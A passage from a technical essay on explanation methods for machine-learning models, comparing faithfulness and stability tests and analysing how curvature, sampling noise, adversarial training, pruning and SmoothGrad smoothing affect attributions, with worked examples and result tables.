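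ROAD, short for "remove and debias", is a deletion test that Rong and colleagues introduced in 2022 to avoid retraining. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the gap harder to detect, and then queries the original model. Like other deletion tests, it measures only the explanation's ranking of pixels.

### Correlation tests

Faithfulness correlation, which Bhatt and colleagues proposed, uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. The experimenter picks many random, equal-sized groups of features and replaces each group with baseline values. The metric is the Pearson correlation, across groups, between the fall in the model's output and the sum of the group's scores. It is 1 if plotting one against the other puts every group exactly on a rising straight line.

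Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so doubling every score makes no difference. Neither does adding the same amount to every score, because all the groups are the same size and their sums change by the same amount. The attributions (12, 3, 2, 1) and (2, −7, −8, −9) therefore get the same result, although the second gives three of the four features a negative effect. Yeh and colleagues replaced the correlation in an earlier test of this kind with mean squared error, partly because it is easier to optimise. Their measure, infidelity, can also detect a shift like this one.

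### Checking that the attribution depends on the model

An attribution can be stable because it ignores the model. For instance, an edge detector outlines the main object in a photograph. The outline barely changes when a few pixels do, and a viewer may find it convincing because it falls on the right object. But the outline would be the same for any model, so it can't explain what a particular model computes.

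In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested attributions by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones and computing the attributions again. Subhash and colleagues describe three versions: randomising all the weights at once, randomising one layer at a time, and randomising layers cumulatively from the output backwards. A related check trains a new network on randomly shuffled labels. In every version the attribution should change a lot, because the network no longer computes the same thing.

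Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals as it works back through the network, failed the weight test, and so did deconvolution, a similar method. The raw gradient and SmoothGrad passed. Sarpong and Commey's survey lists integrated gradients as passing the label test, while the survey by Subhash and colleagues reports that the method's maps for the shuffled labels were visually ambiguous. This may be because integrated gradients multiplies the gradients by the input, so the object's outline can appear in the maps regardless of the gradients.

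The result also depends on whether the map shows signed scores or absolute values. Yeh and colleagues randomised only the last layer of an image network and correlated the pixel rankings from before and after. A low correlation is good because it means the explanation changed with the model. With signed scores, the correlation was between 0.10 and 0.18 for the raw gradient, integrated gradients, the smoothed versions of both, and the square-removal method. With absolute values, it rose to 0.28 for square removal and to between 0.57 and 0.62 for the other four. Absolute values alone could therefore make a method seem to hardly respond to the model when much of its response is in the signs.

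The check applies to a method, not to a single vector of scores. In the one-line model, an attribution of 1 could come from measuring the average slope over a wide interval, or from a program that prints 1 for every model. Only the first method would give a different score if the model became f(x) = 3x + 0.1 sin(50x). A method can also pass the check without being faithful. Random numbers generated from the network's weights would explain nothing, but they would change completely with every new set of weights.

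### Why the tests disagree

The disagreements can be complete reversals. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, construct a model with four features, each present or absent, that outputs 20 when all four are present. They compare three attributions. Infidelity here removes one feature at a time, and the other two tests use the two top-scoring features.

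| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Fall when only the top two remain (lower is better) | Fall when the top two are gone (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each of the three attributions does best on one test. The first exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, and removing feature 1 alone lowers the output by 12. But the effect of feature 1 depends on the other features being present. With only features 1 and 2 present, the output is 1.

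A constructed case proves only that reversals are possible. The evidence on how often they happen with real models is less precise. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Tomsett and colleagues in which several popular faithfulness measures correlated only weakly with one another, and the method that ranked highest on one measure often ranked lowest on another.

Shanklin and colleagues are mainly interested in why this happens. They rewrite eight criteria, including infidelity, faithfulness correlation, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, in a common form that consists of a set of altered inputs to compare with x, a rule for judging the model's response to each one, and a way of combining the judgements into one number. For example, two of the eight, comprehensiveness and the deletion-curve measure, use the same rule for judging a response and differ only in which altered inputs they use. The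 reversal in the one-line model also comes from a change in the altered inputs, since only the step size changed.

One explanation for why faithfulness criteria disagree is that an attribution doesn't come with a definite claim. The same vector could be read as a prediction of how the output will change, a ranking of the features, or a selection of a few of them. Faithfulness requires the claim to be accurate, but someone has to decide what the claim is before anyone can test it. On this view, the criteria test different claims. They are neither rival theories of faithfulness nor noisy measurements of one quantity, so better measurement wouldn't make them agree.

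This is persuasive for the eight criteria, but the result depends partly on which criteria were chosen. Their framework covers only tests that query a fixed model on altered inputs, so it is unsurprising that these tests share a standard of accuracy. ROAR falls outside the framework because it trains new models, and the randomisation check of Adebayo and colleagues would also fall outside it. Some disagreements may also be measurement error, for example when a deletion test produces inputs so odd that the output means little. Shanklin and colleagues allow for this and accept that the choice of replacement value could count as either kind of disagreement.

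If the claim an explanation makes depends on its use, so does the choice of test. Shanklin and colleagues apply this idea to credit denials in the United States, where lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo have proposed choosing the reasons with the largest Shapley values. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only in combination. Missed payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5, each independently. The Shapley value splits the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice limited to two reasons would list the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give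 the applicant no reason to check it.

Scoring each factor by the effect of changing it alone would fix this case but fail in another. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, changing only one doesn't remove the penalty, so both factors score zero. The regulations require accurate reasons but don't specify how to divide a joint effect.

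## Where the instability comes from: the model or the explanation method

If an attribution changes a lot between two nearly identical inputs, the model itself may behave differently at those inputs. But the explanation method may also magnify a difference that hardly affects the output, or it may rely on random samples and give a different answer each time it runs. These causes need different remedies. For example, drawing more samples reduces random noise, but not the variation caused by a real change in the model's slope.

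### Curvature limits how much the gradient can change

Curvature is how fast a model's gradient changes as the input changes. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the output, measures curvature. Its norm is the fastest rate at which the gradient changes in any direction. With a single feature, the norm is the absolute value of f″(x).

Yeh and colleagues show that a limit on curvature also limits the max-sensitivity and the infidelity of the raw gradient. Suppose the Hessian norm is at most L everywhere near x. Then the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, so for any step δ

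‖∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖

and max-sensitivity within a radius r is at most Lr.

The argument for infidelity starts from the same inequality. The gradient predicts that a perturbation I will lower the output by Iᵀ∇f(x). The actual fall depends on all the gradients between x and x − I. At a fraction t of the way, the gradient differs from ∇f(x) by at most Lt‖I‖. The average of t over the whole way is 1/2, so the prediction is wrong by at most L‖I‖²/2. Squaring this and averaging over the perturbations gives

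INFD ≤ (L²/4) × E[‖I‖⁴]

Yeh and colleagues state the bound with 1/2 instead of 1/4, which is also true but looser. If L is zero, the model is linear, and its gradient is perfectly stable and perfectly faithful.

In the one-line model, f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(50x), the second derivative is −250 sin(50x), so L is 250. At x = 0.031 with a radius of 0.01, the bound on max-sensitivity is 2.5 and the actual value is 2.4. The bounds are much less informative over longer distances. For a step of 1 from x = 0, the bound on infidelity is 15,625, but the actual value is 25.3.

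Only curvature can make the raw gradient unstable. The difference between the gradients at two inputs equals the line integral of the Hessian along the straight line between them. If the gradient goes from 6 to −4 over a distance of 0.063, the curvature between the two inputs must average at least 159 in magnitude.

A model can have a lot of curvature without its output changing much. A ripple a·sin(bx) moves the output by at most a, but it changes the slope by up to ab and adds curvature of up to ab². If the ripple in the one-line model were half as high and twice as frequent, the output would be closer to a straight line, but the slope would vary just as widely and the curvature would double to 500. Two models can therefore match on nearly every output, and be equally accurate, while one has far less stable gradients.

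These bounds require second derivatives, which a ReLU network lacks at the boundaries between its linear pieces. Yeh and colleagues therefore use softplus, a smooth approximation of ReLU whose second derivative is at most 1/4. For a single softplus unit with weights w, the curvature is at most ‖w‖²/4. They extend this to deep networks by multiplying the limits for the layers, but the result can be too low. For one feature and two layers with weights 1 and 0.1, it is about 0.0006, although the curvature at x = 0 is about 0.014.

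### What kind of robustness makes an explanation stable

Tan and Tian (2023) prove in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness* that the robustness of a model determines the robustness of its explanations. They conclude that a robust model already has robust explanations, whereas making a non-robust model's explanations more robust can make them less faithful.

The kind of robustness a model needs for stable explanations depends on the attribution method. The raw gradient is stable only if the model's slope changes slowly as the input changes. A model is often called robust if small changes in the input hardly change its output, but such a model can still have an unstable gradient, because small, rapid ripples in the output can change the slope sharply.

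If an explanation method works with differences in output, a stable output is enough to make its explanations stable. Suppose that a small shift in the input changes the output by at most ε, both for the full input and for every copy with some features removed. A Shapley value is an average of differences between two outputs. Each difference changes by at most 2ε, so the Shapley value does too, however much curvature the model has. The same argument works for occlusion. The condition may fail for copies with features removed, because they may look nothing like the training data, and a model that is robust on ordinary inputs may not be robust on them. Khan and colleagues' guarantees for SHAP also depend on how smooth the model is.

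The choice of explanation method can greatly affect stability. With a single feature, the integrated gradients score is the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline. For the one-line model with a baseline of −1, this score changes from 0.97 at x = 0 to 1.04 at x = 0.063, while the raw gradient changes from 6 to −4.

It would be easy to miss this by looking only at upper bounds. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, analyse a one-layer model f(x) = g(wᵀx) and conclude that curvature governs the stability of integrated gradients as well as of the raw gradient. For the raw gradient, they bound the change in the attribution by max|g″| × ‖w‖² times the distance moved. For integrated gradients with baseline x′, the multiplier is

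max|g′| × ‖w‖ + ½ × max|g″| × ‖w‖² × ‖x − x′‖

In the one-line model with a baseline at distance 1, this bound allows the score to change at a rate of up to 131, and the curvature term accounts for 125 of that. The score actually changes at the rate f′(x), which never exceeds 6, so a large bound is not evidence that the explanation is unstable.

### When the explanation changes much more than the model

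If a method's scores change a lot when the model's output changes only a little, some of those scores must be wrong. Yeh and colleagues prove a version of this, and the one-line model illustrates the argument.

If a perturbation lowers x by 1, the gradient at x = 0 predicts that the output will fall by 6, while the gradient at x = 0.063 predicts that it will rise by 4. The two predictions differ by 10. But the output varies by at most 0.13 within 0.063 of x = 0, and by at most 0.17 within 0.063 of x = −1, where the perturbation moves the first input. The actual changes in output can therefore differ by at most 0.30. The two absolute prediction errors must add up to at least 9.7, so at least one of them is 4.85 or more, and its square is at least 23.5. The actual squared error is 25.3 at both inputs.

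In general, write A for the largest change in the predicted fall IᵀΦ when x moves by up to r, averaged over perturbations. Write B for the largest average change in the output when x moves by up to r, and B′ for the same thing starting from x − I. If A is greater than B + B′, then

highest infidelity within r of x ≥ ((A − B − B′)/2)²

The theorem does not show which explanation is wrong, so the one at x might be accurate. Its conclusion also depends on the size of the perturbation. If the perturbation lowers x by only 0.001, the gradient's predictions at the two inputs differ by 0.01. That is less than B, so the theorem implies nothing, and the gradient is almost exactly right for such a small step.

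High max-sensitivity alone is not enough for the theorem to apply. Yeh and colleagues suggest that max-sensitivity can be used in place of A, but their proof shows only that A is at most max-sensitivity times the average size of the perturbations. If an attribution changed a lot, but only for features that the perturbations never touch, A would still be zero. The converse of the theorem is also false, because a constant explanation has A = 0 but can have arbitrarily high infidelity.

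### Noise from random sampling

Repeated runs of LIME or KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP that fits a weighted regression to sampled combinations of features) can give different scores for the same model and input, so this variation contains no information about the model.

The effect is easiest to calculate for a method that averages n independent samples. Let Φ(x) be the attribution it would give with unlimited samples, Φ̂(x) its estimate from n samples, and V(x) the variance of a single sample, added up over the features. For two inputs x and y with independent samples,

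E‖Φ̂(x) − Φ̂(y)‖² = ‖Φ(x) − Φ(y)‖² + (V(x) + V(y))/n

The first term on the right is the change in the underlying attribution, which does not depend on the number of samples, n. The other term is noise, which shrinks as n grows.

The earlier example model outputs the smaller of two numbers, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Whichever feature comes second in the order gets all the credit, so a Shapley estimate from a single random order is either (0, 1) or (1, 0). Two runs on the same input give opposite explanations half the time. When the estimate averages 100 random orders, each score has a standard deviation of only 0.05 around the correct value of 0.5.

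More samples make this estimate more faithful as well as more stable. Suppose the faithfulness test sets one randomly chosen feature to zero, which lowers the output by 1 whichever feature is chosen. With n sampled orders, the expected squared difference between the estimate and this drop is 0.25 + 0.25/n. It falls from 0.5 with one order to 0.2525 with 100, but it can't fall below 0.25, because the exact Shapley value is 0.5 and the drop is 1. LIME and KernelSHAP fit regressions instead of taking plain averages, so these formulas apply to them only approximately, but their sampling noise also shrinks with more samples.

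Halving the noise takes four times as many samples, and the extra computation can be a serious problem with large inputs. When Yeh and colleagues ran KernelSHAP on ImageNet photographs, it produced only random noise, even after they merged the pixels into two-by-two blocks, so they left it out of the comparison. The low correlation between repeated runs in *Beyond Surface Alignment* also came from fairly small samples.

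Fixing the random seed takes much less computation and makes repeated runs identical, but it doesn't make them more accurate. In the example, a user with a fixed seed and one sampled order might get (0, 1) every time. A good first check on any unstable explanation that uses sampling is therefore to run the method on one unchanged input with several seeds.

### Changing the model by adversarial training

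To find out how much instability comes from the model, researchers can keep the attribution method fixed and change the model. They have mostly done this with adversarial training, which searches at each training step for small changes to the inputs that raise the model's error as much as possible, then trains the model on the changed inputs. This is meant to make the model's output less sensitive to small perturbations.

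Yeh and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect more stable gradients from this. For a classifier with two classes and the usual logistic loss, they prove that, if the alterations have size at most ε,

adversarial loss ≤ ordinary loss + ε × E‖∇f(x)‖ + (ε²/2) × E[largest Hessian norm within ε of x]

They argue that lowering the adversarial loss in effect penalises large gradients and high curvature. However, adversarial training can lower this loss while the gradients and curvature stay large. For example, adding a ripple of height 0.001 and frequency 100,000 to a model changes the loss on any example by at most 0.001, but it can change the slope by 100 and add curvature of up to 10 million. Removing such a ripple would barely lower the adversarial loss, so experiments are needed to show whether adversarial training produces smooth gradients in practice.

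Yeh and colleagues compared an ordinary network for MNIST's handwritten digits with an adversarially trained one. The table gives their results for four methods. Square removal is the attribution they designed to minimise infidelity on this test.

| Method | Max-sensitivity, ordinary network | Max-sensitivity, adversarially trained | Infidelity, ordinary network | Infidelity, adversarially trained |
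|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 2.32 | 0.21 | 2.42 | 0.36 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.05 | 0.16 | 1.78 | 0.21 |
| SHAP | 0.35 | 0.23 | 1.20 | 0.14 |
| Square removal | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.06 |

Both measures improved for every method. SHAP was already fairly stable on the ordinary network and improved by only about a third, as one would expect if curvature has less effect on methods based on output differences.

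I trust the direction of the improvement for the raw gradient much more than its size. The paper gives the raw gradient's max-sensitivity on MNIST as 2.32 in one place and 0.56 in another, although the figures for SHAP and square removal are the same in both. Yeh and colleagues also describe scaling every attribution to length 1 before measuring sensitivity. Two such vectors can differ by at most 2, so that procedure can't produce 2.32. If 0.56 is the right starting point, max-sensitivity fell by a factor of less than three, not eleven.

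### Why infidelity is hard to compare between models

Infidelity is measured in squared units of the model's output. Dividing all of a classifier's raw scores by 10 would leave every predicted label the same, but the output changes and the best-fitting attribution would both shrink by a factor of 10. Infidelity would then fall by a factor of 100, even though the explanation would be no better. Rescaling the attribution to fit as well as possible, as Yeh and colleagues do, doesn't solve this, because the remaining errors are still in the units of the output.

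This matters for adversarial training because it is meant to make the output change less. In the table, infidelity fell by a factor of 6 to 9 for all four methods. A network that computed the same thing, but whose output changed about 2.7 times less, would produce similar drops.

Dividing each method's infidelity by that of square removal cancels out the units. The raw gradient's infidelity was 5.3 times that of square removal on the ordinary network and 6 times on the adversarially trained one, so by this measure the raw gradient did not become more faithful. Square removal's infidelity also fell, perhaps because the adversarially trained network is easier to describe with one score per pixel, or only because its outputs change less.

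Dividing infidelity by the average squared change in the output would help distinguish these. This ratio would be 1 for an attribution of all zeros and 0 for a perfect one, whatever the units. Yeh and colleagues don't report it, so their experiment is reasonable evidence that adversarial training makes explanations more stable but weak evidence that it makes them more faithful.

### Sparser maps with mixed stability

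Bhusal and colleagues got a less favourable result when they measured stability relative to the output. They used Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and ImageNette (ten classes from ImageNet). For each dataset they trained three networks, one ordinary, one adversarially trained, and one adversarially trained with an extra smoothing block. They then explained the networks' predictions on 1,000 test images that all three classified correctly.

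The smoothing block comes after the network's first main block. It blurs the activation grids with a small Gaussian filter, mixes the blurred grids together and adds the result to the originals. SmoothGrad, by contrast, averages explanations and does not change the model.

Adversarial training made the saliency maps sparser, with most of the total score in fewer pixels. On CIFAR-10, the raw gradient's Gini index rose from 0.49 to 0.68. The index is 0 when all pixels score equally and approaches 1 when a single pixel has the whole score. The maps also changed less in structure when Bhusal and colleagues added noise to the images, and the smoothing block reduced the change further. Part of this stability may be a side effect of sparsity, since large areas with scores near zero will match before and after the noise.

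Relative output stability, the percentage change in the attribution divided by the change in the logits, got worse. Each pair of figures in the table gives the value for the raw gradient first, then the value for integrated gradients.

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy | Relative output stability (lower is more stable) | ROAD score (higher is more faithful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 89.9% | 11.03, 7.26 | 0.22, 0.32 |
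| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial | 79.9% | 13.12, 9.19 | 0.21, 0.31 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial with smoothing | 80.3% | 11.77, 8.56 | 0.23, 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9% | 2.33, 4.25 | 0.20, 0.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 80.5% | 2.55, 4.48 | 0.23, 0.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial with smoothing | 80.8% | 2.54, 4.36 | 0.24, 0.49 |
| ImageNette | Ordinary | 96.3% | 2.74, 5.56 | 0.13, 0.33 |
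| ImageNette | Adversarial | 70.8% | 2.88, 5.60 | 0.13, 0.40 |
| ImageNette | Adversarial with smoothing | 66.6% | 2.77, 5.57 | 0.19, 0.38 |

Bhusal and colleagues describe the smoothing block as restoring stability, but in these results it does so only partly. It recovers between 5% and 79% of the stability lost to adversarial training, and the ordinary network remains the most stable in all six comparisons. (A later table in the paper gives 4.16 instead of 4.36 for integrated gradients on CIFAR-10, which would put the smoothed network ahead in that one case.)

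The kind of filter also affects stability. On ImageNette, mean and median filters made both attribution methods more stable than on the ordinary network. On Fashion-MNIST, the same filters made integrated gradients less stable than adversarial training alone did, with scores of 10.18 and 11.94 compared with 9.19.

The ROAD scores, which come from removing the top-ranked pixels, mostly did not fall. Compared with adversarial training alone, smoothing raised the scores for the raw gradient on all three datasets. For integrated gradients, they fell slightly on two datasets and stayed the same on CIFAR-10.

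Relative output stability has the opposite problem to infidelity when the models differ. If a network's logits change less, the denominator is smaller, so the same percentage change in the explanation counts as more instability. Dividing all the logits by 10 would make the score 10 times worse, as long as the denominator stayed above its floor. A network with steadier outputs could therefore have lower infidelity but worse relative output stability than another network with the same explanations. This may explain some of the apparent conflict between the two studies, though neither reports the output changes needed to check.

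Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate raw-gradient maps for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 images on a five-point scale. Their average agreement that the explanation made them trust the classification was 2.02 for the ordinary networks, 3.08 after adversarial training and 3.14 with smoothing added. Yet on both datasets the smoothed networks make about twice as many mistakes as the ordinary ones. The students didn't know which network produced each map, so their ratings reflect how convincing the maps look, not whether the model should be trusted.

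### Removing weights from the model

Adversarial training is slow because each update requires a search for harmful alterations, which took 40 steps in the Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments. Chen and colleagues offer their ranking-based training as a faster alternative. *Robust Ranking Explanations* (Chen et al., 2023), a workshop paper on the same method, proves a connection between the method and adversarial training and reports that the method retains accuracy.

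Pruning, which deletes some of a network's weights, is another option that takes less computation. In *Smaller is Better*, Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested it on classifiers for American and German traffic signs. They removed about 10% to 20% of the weights before or after training, and sometimes trained the network further afterwards.

When Suwal and colleagues removed the pixels that the raw gradient ranked highest, accuracy on the American signs fell faster for nearly all the pruned networks than for the ordinary one, which they interpret as greater faithfulness. On the German signs, the curves for the pruned and ordinary networks overlapped. One version of pruning made the maps clearly less sparse, and the others hardly changed the sparsity scores. Even so, they thought the pruned networks' maps looked clearer.

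Accuracy may fall faster in the pruned network because that network is less robust to missing pixels in general, rather than because its explanation is better. Removing pixels in random order from each network would help distinguish these possibilities.

The study doesn't measure stability under small changes to the input. Suwal and colleagues expect pruning to stabilise explanations because it should make gradients smaller, but a gradient's size doesn't determine its stability. For example, the model f(x) = 100x has a large gradient that is the same for every input. Suwal and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Hanxiao Tan, who removed the least important neurons from trained networks without changing their predictions and found that the explanations could collapse.

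Their results for adversarial training differ from Bhusal and colleagues' results, even though the teams overlap. Training with weak alterations made the maps for American signs noisier rather than sparser. Alterations ten times larger made the maps look sparser, but the sparsity scores didn't improve and accuracy dropped from 97% to 93%. The effect of adversarial training on explanations evidently depends on the data and on how strong the training is.

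### A retrained model is a different model

All these experiments improve explanations by replacing the model. That may be a good idea for someone still choosing a model, but it doesn't produce a better explanation of the original one.

Suppose a lender retrains the one-line credit model and the ripple disappears, leaving f(x) = x. The gradient is now 1 for every applicant, so it is perfectly stable and faithful to the new model. But the old model scored the applicant at x = 0.063, where a small rise in income would have lowered the score. An explanation of the new model would wrongly imply that the rise would have increased it, so anyone investigating a past decision has to explain the model that made it.

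The replacement model may also be less accurate. In experiments by Bhusal and colleagues, adversarial training lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and by about 25 on ImageNette. Pruning usually lowered it less. In experiments by Suwal and colleagues, pruning one network design reduced accuracy on the American signs from 97.6% to between 91.3% and 95.4%, while on the German signs some pruned networks were slightly more accurate than the original.

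Even routine retraining on new data can change the explanations. *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (Meyer, Ley and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a lender who tells a rejected applicant that a low salary was the main reason. The applicant finds a better-paid job, but by then the lender has updated the model, and credit score has become the main factor. Stability across retrained models is different from stability across similar inputs, but it also depends on curvature.

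Meyer and colleagues analyse what happens when a lender continues training a model on a slightly changed dataset. They assume that training penalises large weights, that the loss is roughly quadratic near the solution, and that each dataset leads to a single solution. The distance that the model's parameters θ move is then limited by

‖θ₂ − θ₁‖ ≤ √(K × d/γ) + C

where K measures how strongly the original model responds to changes in its input, d is the distance between the datasets, γ is the strength of the penalty on large weights, and C is a small constant. For a network with one hidden layer, they also show that a given movement of the parameters changes the gradients less when the weights are small and the activation function has little curvature.

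In experiments by Meyer and colleagues, standard training gave explanations that were not very stable across updates, and the changes their theory recommends made them more stable. A lender could therefore make explanations last longer by choosing a smoother model from the start. Meyer and colleagues note that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a model that doesn't meet them may still keep its explanations after an update.

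## How moderate smoothing can improve both

Smoothing changes only the explanation of the model's output. The standard method is still SmoothGrad, which averages raw gradients over noisy copies of the input. For instance, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses it to reduce noise in maps of the training-image pixels that influenced a prediction. According to the paper, it is uncertain whether the removed noise reflects real features of the model or a limitation of the attribution method.

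Averaging makes an explanation more stable. It can also make the explanation more faithful if the faithfulness test changes the input so much that the local slope poorly predicts how the output changes.

### The gradient of a blurred model

Write z for Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every feature. Define a blurred copy of the model, whose output at x is the original model's average output over noisy copies of x:

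f_σ(x) = E[f(x + z)]

The derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives, so

∇f_σ(x) = E[∇f(x + z)]

With unlimited noisy copies, SmoothGrad computes the right-hand side, so it equals the raw gradient of the blurred model. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, use this identity to explain why SmoothGrad is stable. The identity holds for ReLU networks despite their kinks, because random noise almost never lands exactly on one. It fails for models whose output jumps, such as decision trees. A tree's gradient is zero everywhere except at the jumps, so SmoothGrad returns zero even though the blurred tree has a nonzero gradient.

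In the one-line model, f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(50x), blurring keeps the line and shrinks the ripple:

f_σ(x) = x + 0.1 exp(−(50σ)²/2) sin(50x)

The smoothed gradient is

1 + 5 exp(−(50σ)²/2) cos(50x)

The swing of ±5 falls to about ±3.0 at σ = 0.02 and ±0.2 at σ = 0.05. The raw gradients for the two loan applicants at x = 0 and x = 0.063 were 6 and −4. They become 4.0 and −2.0 with σ = 0.02, and 1.2 and 0.8 with σ = 0.05.

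The noise doesn't have to be Gaussian. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) derives SmoothGrad as one member of a large family of methods that blur the model with different noise distributions, and compares five of them. One of its tests measured how well the maps matched the objects that people had marked in photographs. The raw gradient scored 0.64 and the five smoothed versions scored between 0.67 and 0.70, so the shape of the noise made little difference. (This is a test of plausibility, not of faithfulness.)

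In practice SmoothGrad uses a limited number of copies. The paper recommends about 50, which would be too few for the one-line model. With σ = 0.05, the gradients at the noisy copies have a standard deviation of about 3.5, so an average of 50 has a standard error of 0.5. That is larger than the difference between the blurred gradients at the two applicants, which is 0.44. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 5,000 copies.

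Some methods avoid sampling by softening the network. Wang and colleagues describe a result by Dombrowski and colleagues that, in networks with one hidden layer, replacing the ReLU units with softplus units gives a raw gradient close to the original network's SmoothGrad. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) also softens a network's on/off decisions with a formula instead of repeated noisy runs, and finds that this works well together with SmoothGrad.

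### How fast the smoothed gradient can change

Smoothing limits the curvature of the model's output, which is how quickly its gradient changes. Wang and colleagues prove that if the output always stays between −F and F, the smoothed gradient changes by at most 2F/σ² per unit of distance, where σ is the smoothing width. This limit does not depend on how rapidly the original output fluctuates.

For the one-line model, only the ripple matters, because the straight line adds the same slope everywhere. The ripple has a height of 0.1, so with σ = 0.05 the limit is 80. The smoothed gradient's actual maximum rate of change is 11, compared with 250 for the raw gradient. If the ripple were twice as frequent, the raw gradient's maximum rate would rise to 1,000, but the limit would still be 80. So if a model's output hardly changes and σ is large enough, its smoothed gradient must be fairly stable, even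 if its raw gradient isn't.

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) gives another limit on how fast the smoothed gradient can change. If the length of the raw gradient never exceeds G, the paper's limit is G/(2σ), which is too low by up to a factor of about 1.6. For example, the raw gradient of f(x) = |x| is −1 or 1, so G is 1, but the smoothed gradient changes at a rate of 0.8/σ at x = 0. The proof omits a factor of 2, and G/σ is a valid limit.

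These limits also keep the local Lipschitz estimate finite for ReLU networks. For max(0, x), the smoothed gradient is the fraction of noisy copies of x that are above zero. This fraction rises from 0 to 1 as x increases, with a slope of at most 0.4/σ.

### When the smoothed gradient is the most faithful attribution

Suppose a test of infidelity uses Gaussian perturbations, with standard deviation σ in every feature. The general formula for the attribution with the lowest infidelity then simplifies to

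Φ* = E[I (f(x) − f(x − I))] / σ²

Stein's lemma, a standard identity for Gaussian averages, turns the right-hand side into the average gradient over noisy copies of x. So SmoothGrad with width σ has the lowest infidelity of any attribution when the perturbations also have width σ. On that test, it is at least as faithful as the raw gradient for any model. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024), a paper on the drawbacks of smoothing, uses the same lemma in its proofs.

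Moderate smoothing can improve both stability and faithfulness because the lowest-infidelity attribution is the best linear fit to the output changes around x, and the slope of that fit is an average. LIME also uses a linear fit, and *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* proves that a variant called C-LIME gives the same attribution as SmoothGrad on average.

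The table shows results for the one-line model at x = 0. The last two columns give the infidelity for Gaussian perturbations with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.05.

| Smoothing width σ | Attribution | Max-sensitivity, radius 0.1 | Infidelity, perturbations of 0.02 | Infidelity, perturbations of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (raw gradient) | 6.00 | 10 | 0.0022 | 0.062 |
| 0.02 | 4.03 | 6.1 | 0.0006 | 0.025 |
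| 0.05 | 1.22 | 0.44 | 0.0038 | 0.0049 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | less than 0.0001 | 0.0043 | 0.0050 |

In the table, max-sensitivity falls as the smoothing width increases. Infidelity falls until the smoothing width matches the size of the perturbations, then rises. For perturbations of 0.02, smoothing with σ = 0.02 improves both stability and faithfulness, while σ = 0.05 produces explanations that are more stable but less faithful than those with no smoothing.

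This result covers only Gaussian perturbations of one size. Many faithfulness tests instead remove pixels or whole regions, and Yeh and colleagues have more general theorems that apply to these tests. Their theorems also cover smoothing any attribution, not just the raw gradient.

### A limit on max-sensitivity after smoothing

Yeh and colleagues prove that the max-sensitivity of a smoothed explanation at x is at most the average max-sensitivity of the original explanation around x, weighted in the same way as the smoothing.

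The proof is short. Moving the input by u moves every noisy copy by u as well. The smoothed explanation therefore changes by the average of the changes at the individual copies. An average of vectors is never longer than their average length, and each change is no larger than the max-sensitivity at that copy. (The smoothing has to use the same weights around every input.)

This explains why a few very unstable spots have less effect after smoothing, but it greatly understates the benefit when changes in the gradients cancel. In the one-line model with σ = 0.05 and a radius of 0.1, the average max-sensitivity around x = 0 is 8.2. The smoothed explanation has a max-sensitivity of 0.44, because some gradients rise as the input moves and others fall.

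The theorem also allows smoothing to make an explanation less stable at a particular input. For example, the gradient of max(0, x) is 0 everywhere within 0.01 of x = −0.1, so its max-sensitivity for that radius is 0. With σ = 0.1, the share of noisy copies that land above zero depends on x, so the smoothed gradient changes by about 0.025 within the same radius. Smoothing spreads the jump at zero over a wider area, which makes the explanation far more stable near the jump but slightly less stable further away.

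### When infidelity falls after smoothing

The theorem on faithfulness also compares the smoothed explanation with the original explanations around x. Write INFD̄ for their average infidelity, each measured at its own input. Then

infidelity of the smoothed explanation at x ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) × INFD̄

Both constants come from using the explanations of neighbouring inputs to predict what a perturbation does at x.

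C₁ measures how much the model's real behaviour differs between x and its neighbours. It is the average squared difference between the output changes that the same perturbation causes at x and at a neighbour, divided by the average squared error of the neighbours' predictions. It is small when the explanations vary much more than the behaviour they are supposed to predict.

C₂ measures how well the neighbours' errors cancel. It is the square of their average error divided by the average of their squared errors. If every neighbour makes the same error, C₂ is 1 and averaging achieves nothing. If half predict 5 too much and half 5 too little, it is 0. (Both constants are maximums over all inputs x, so they describe the worst case.)

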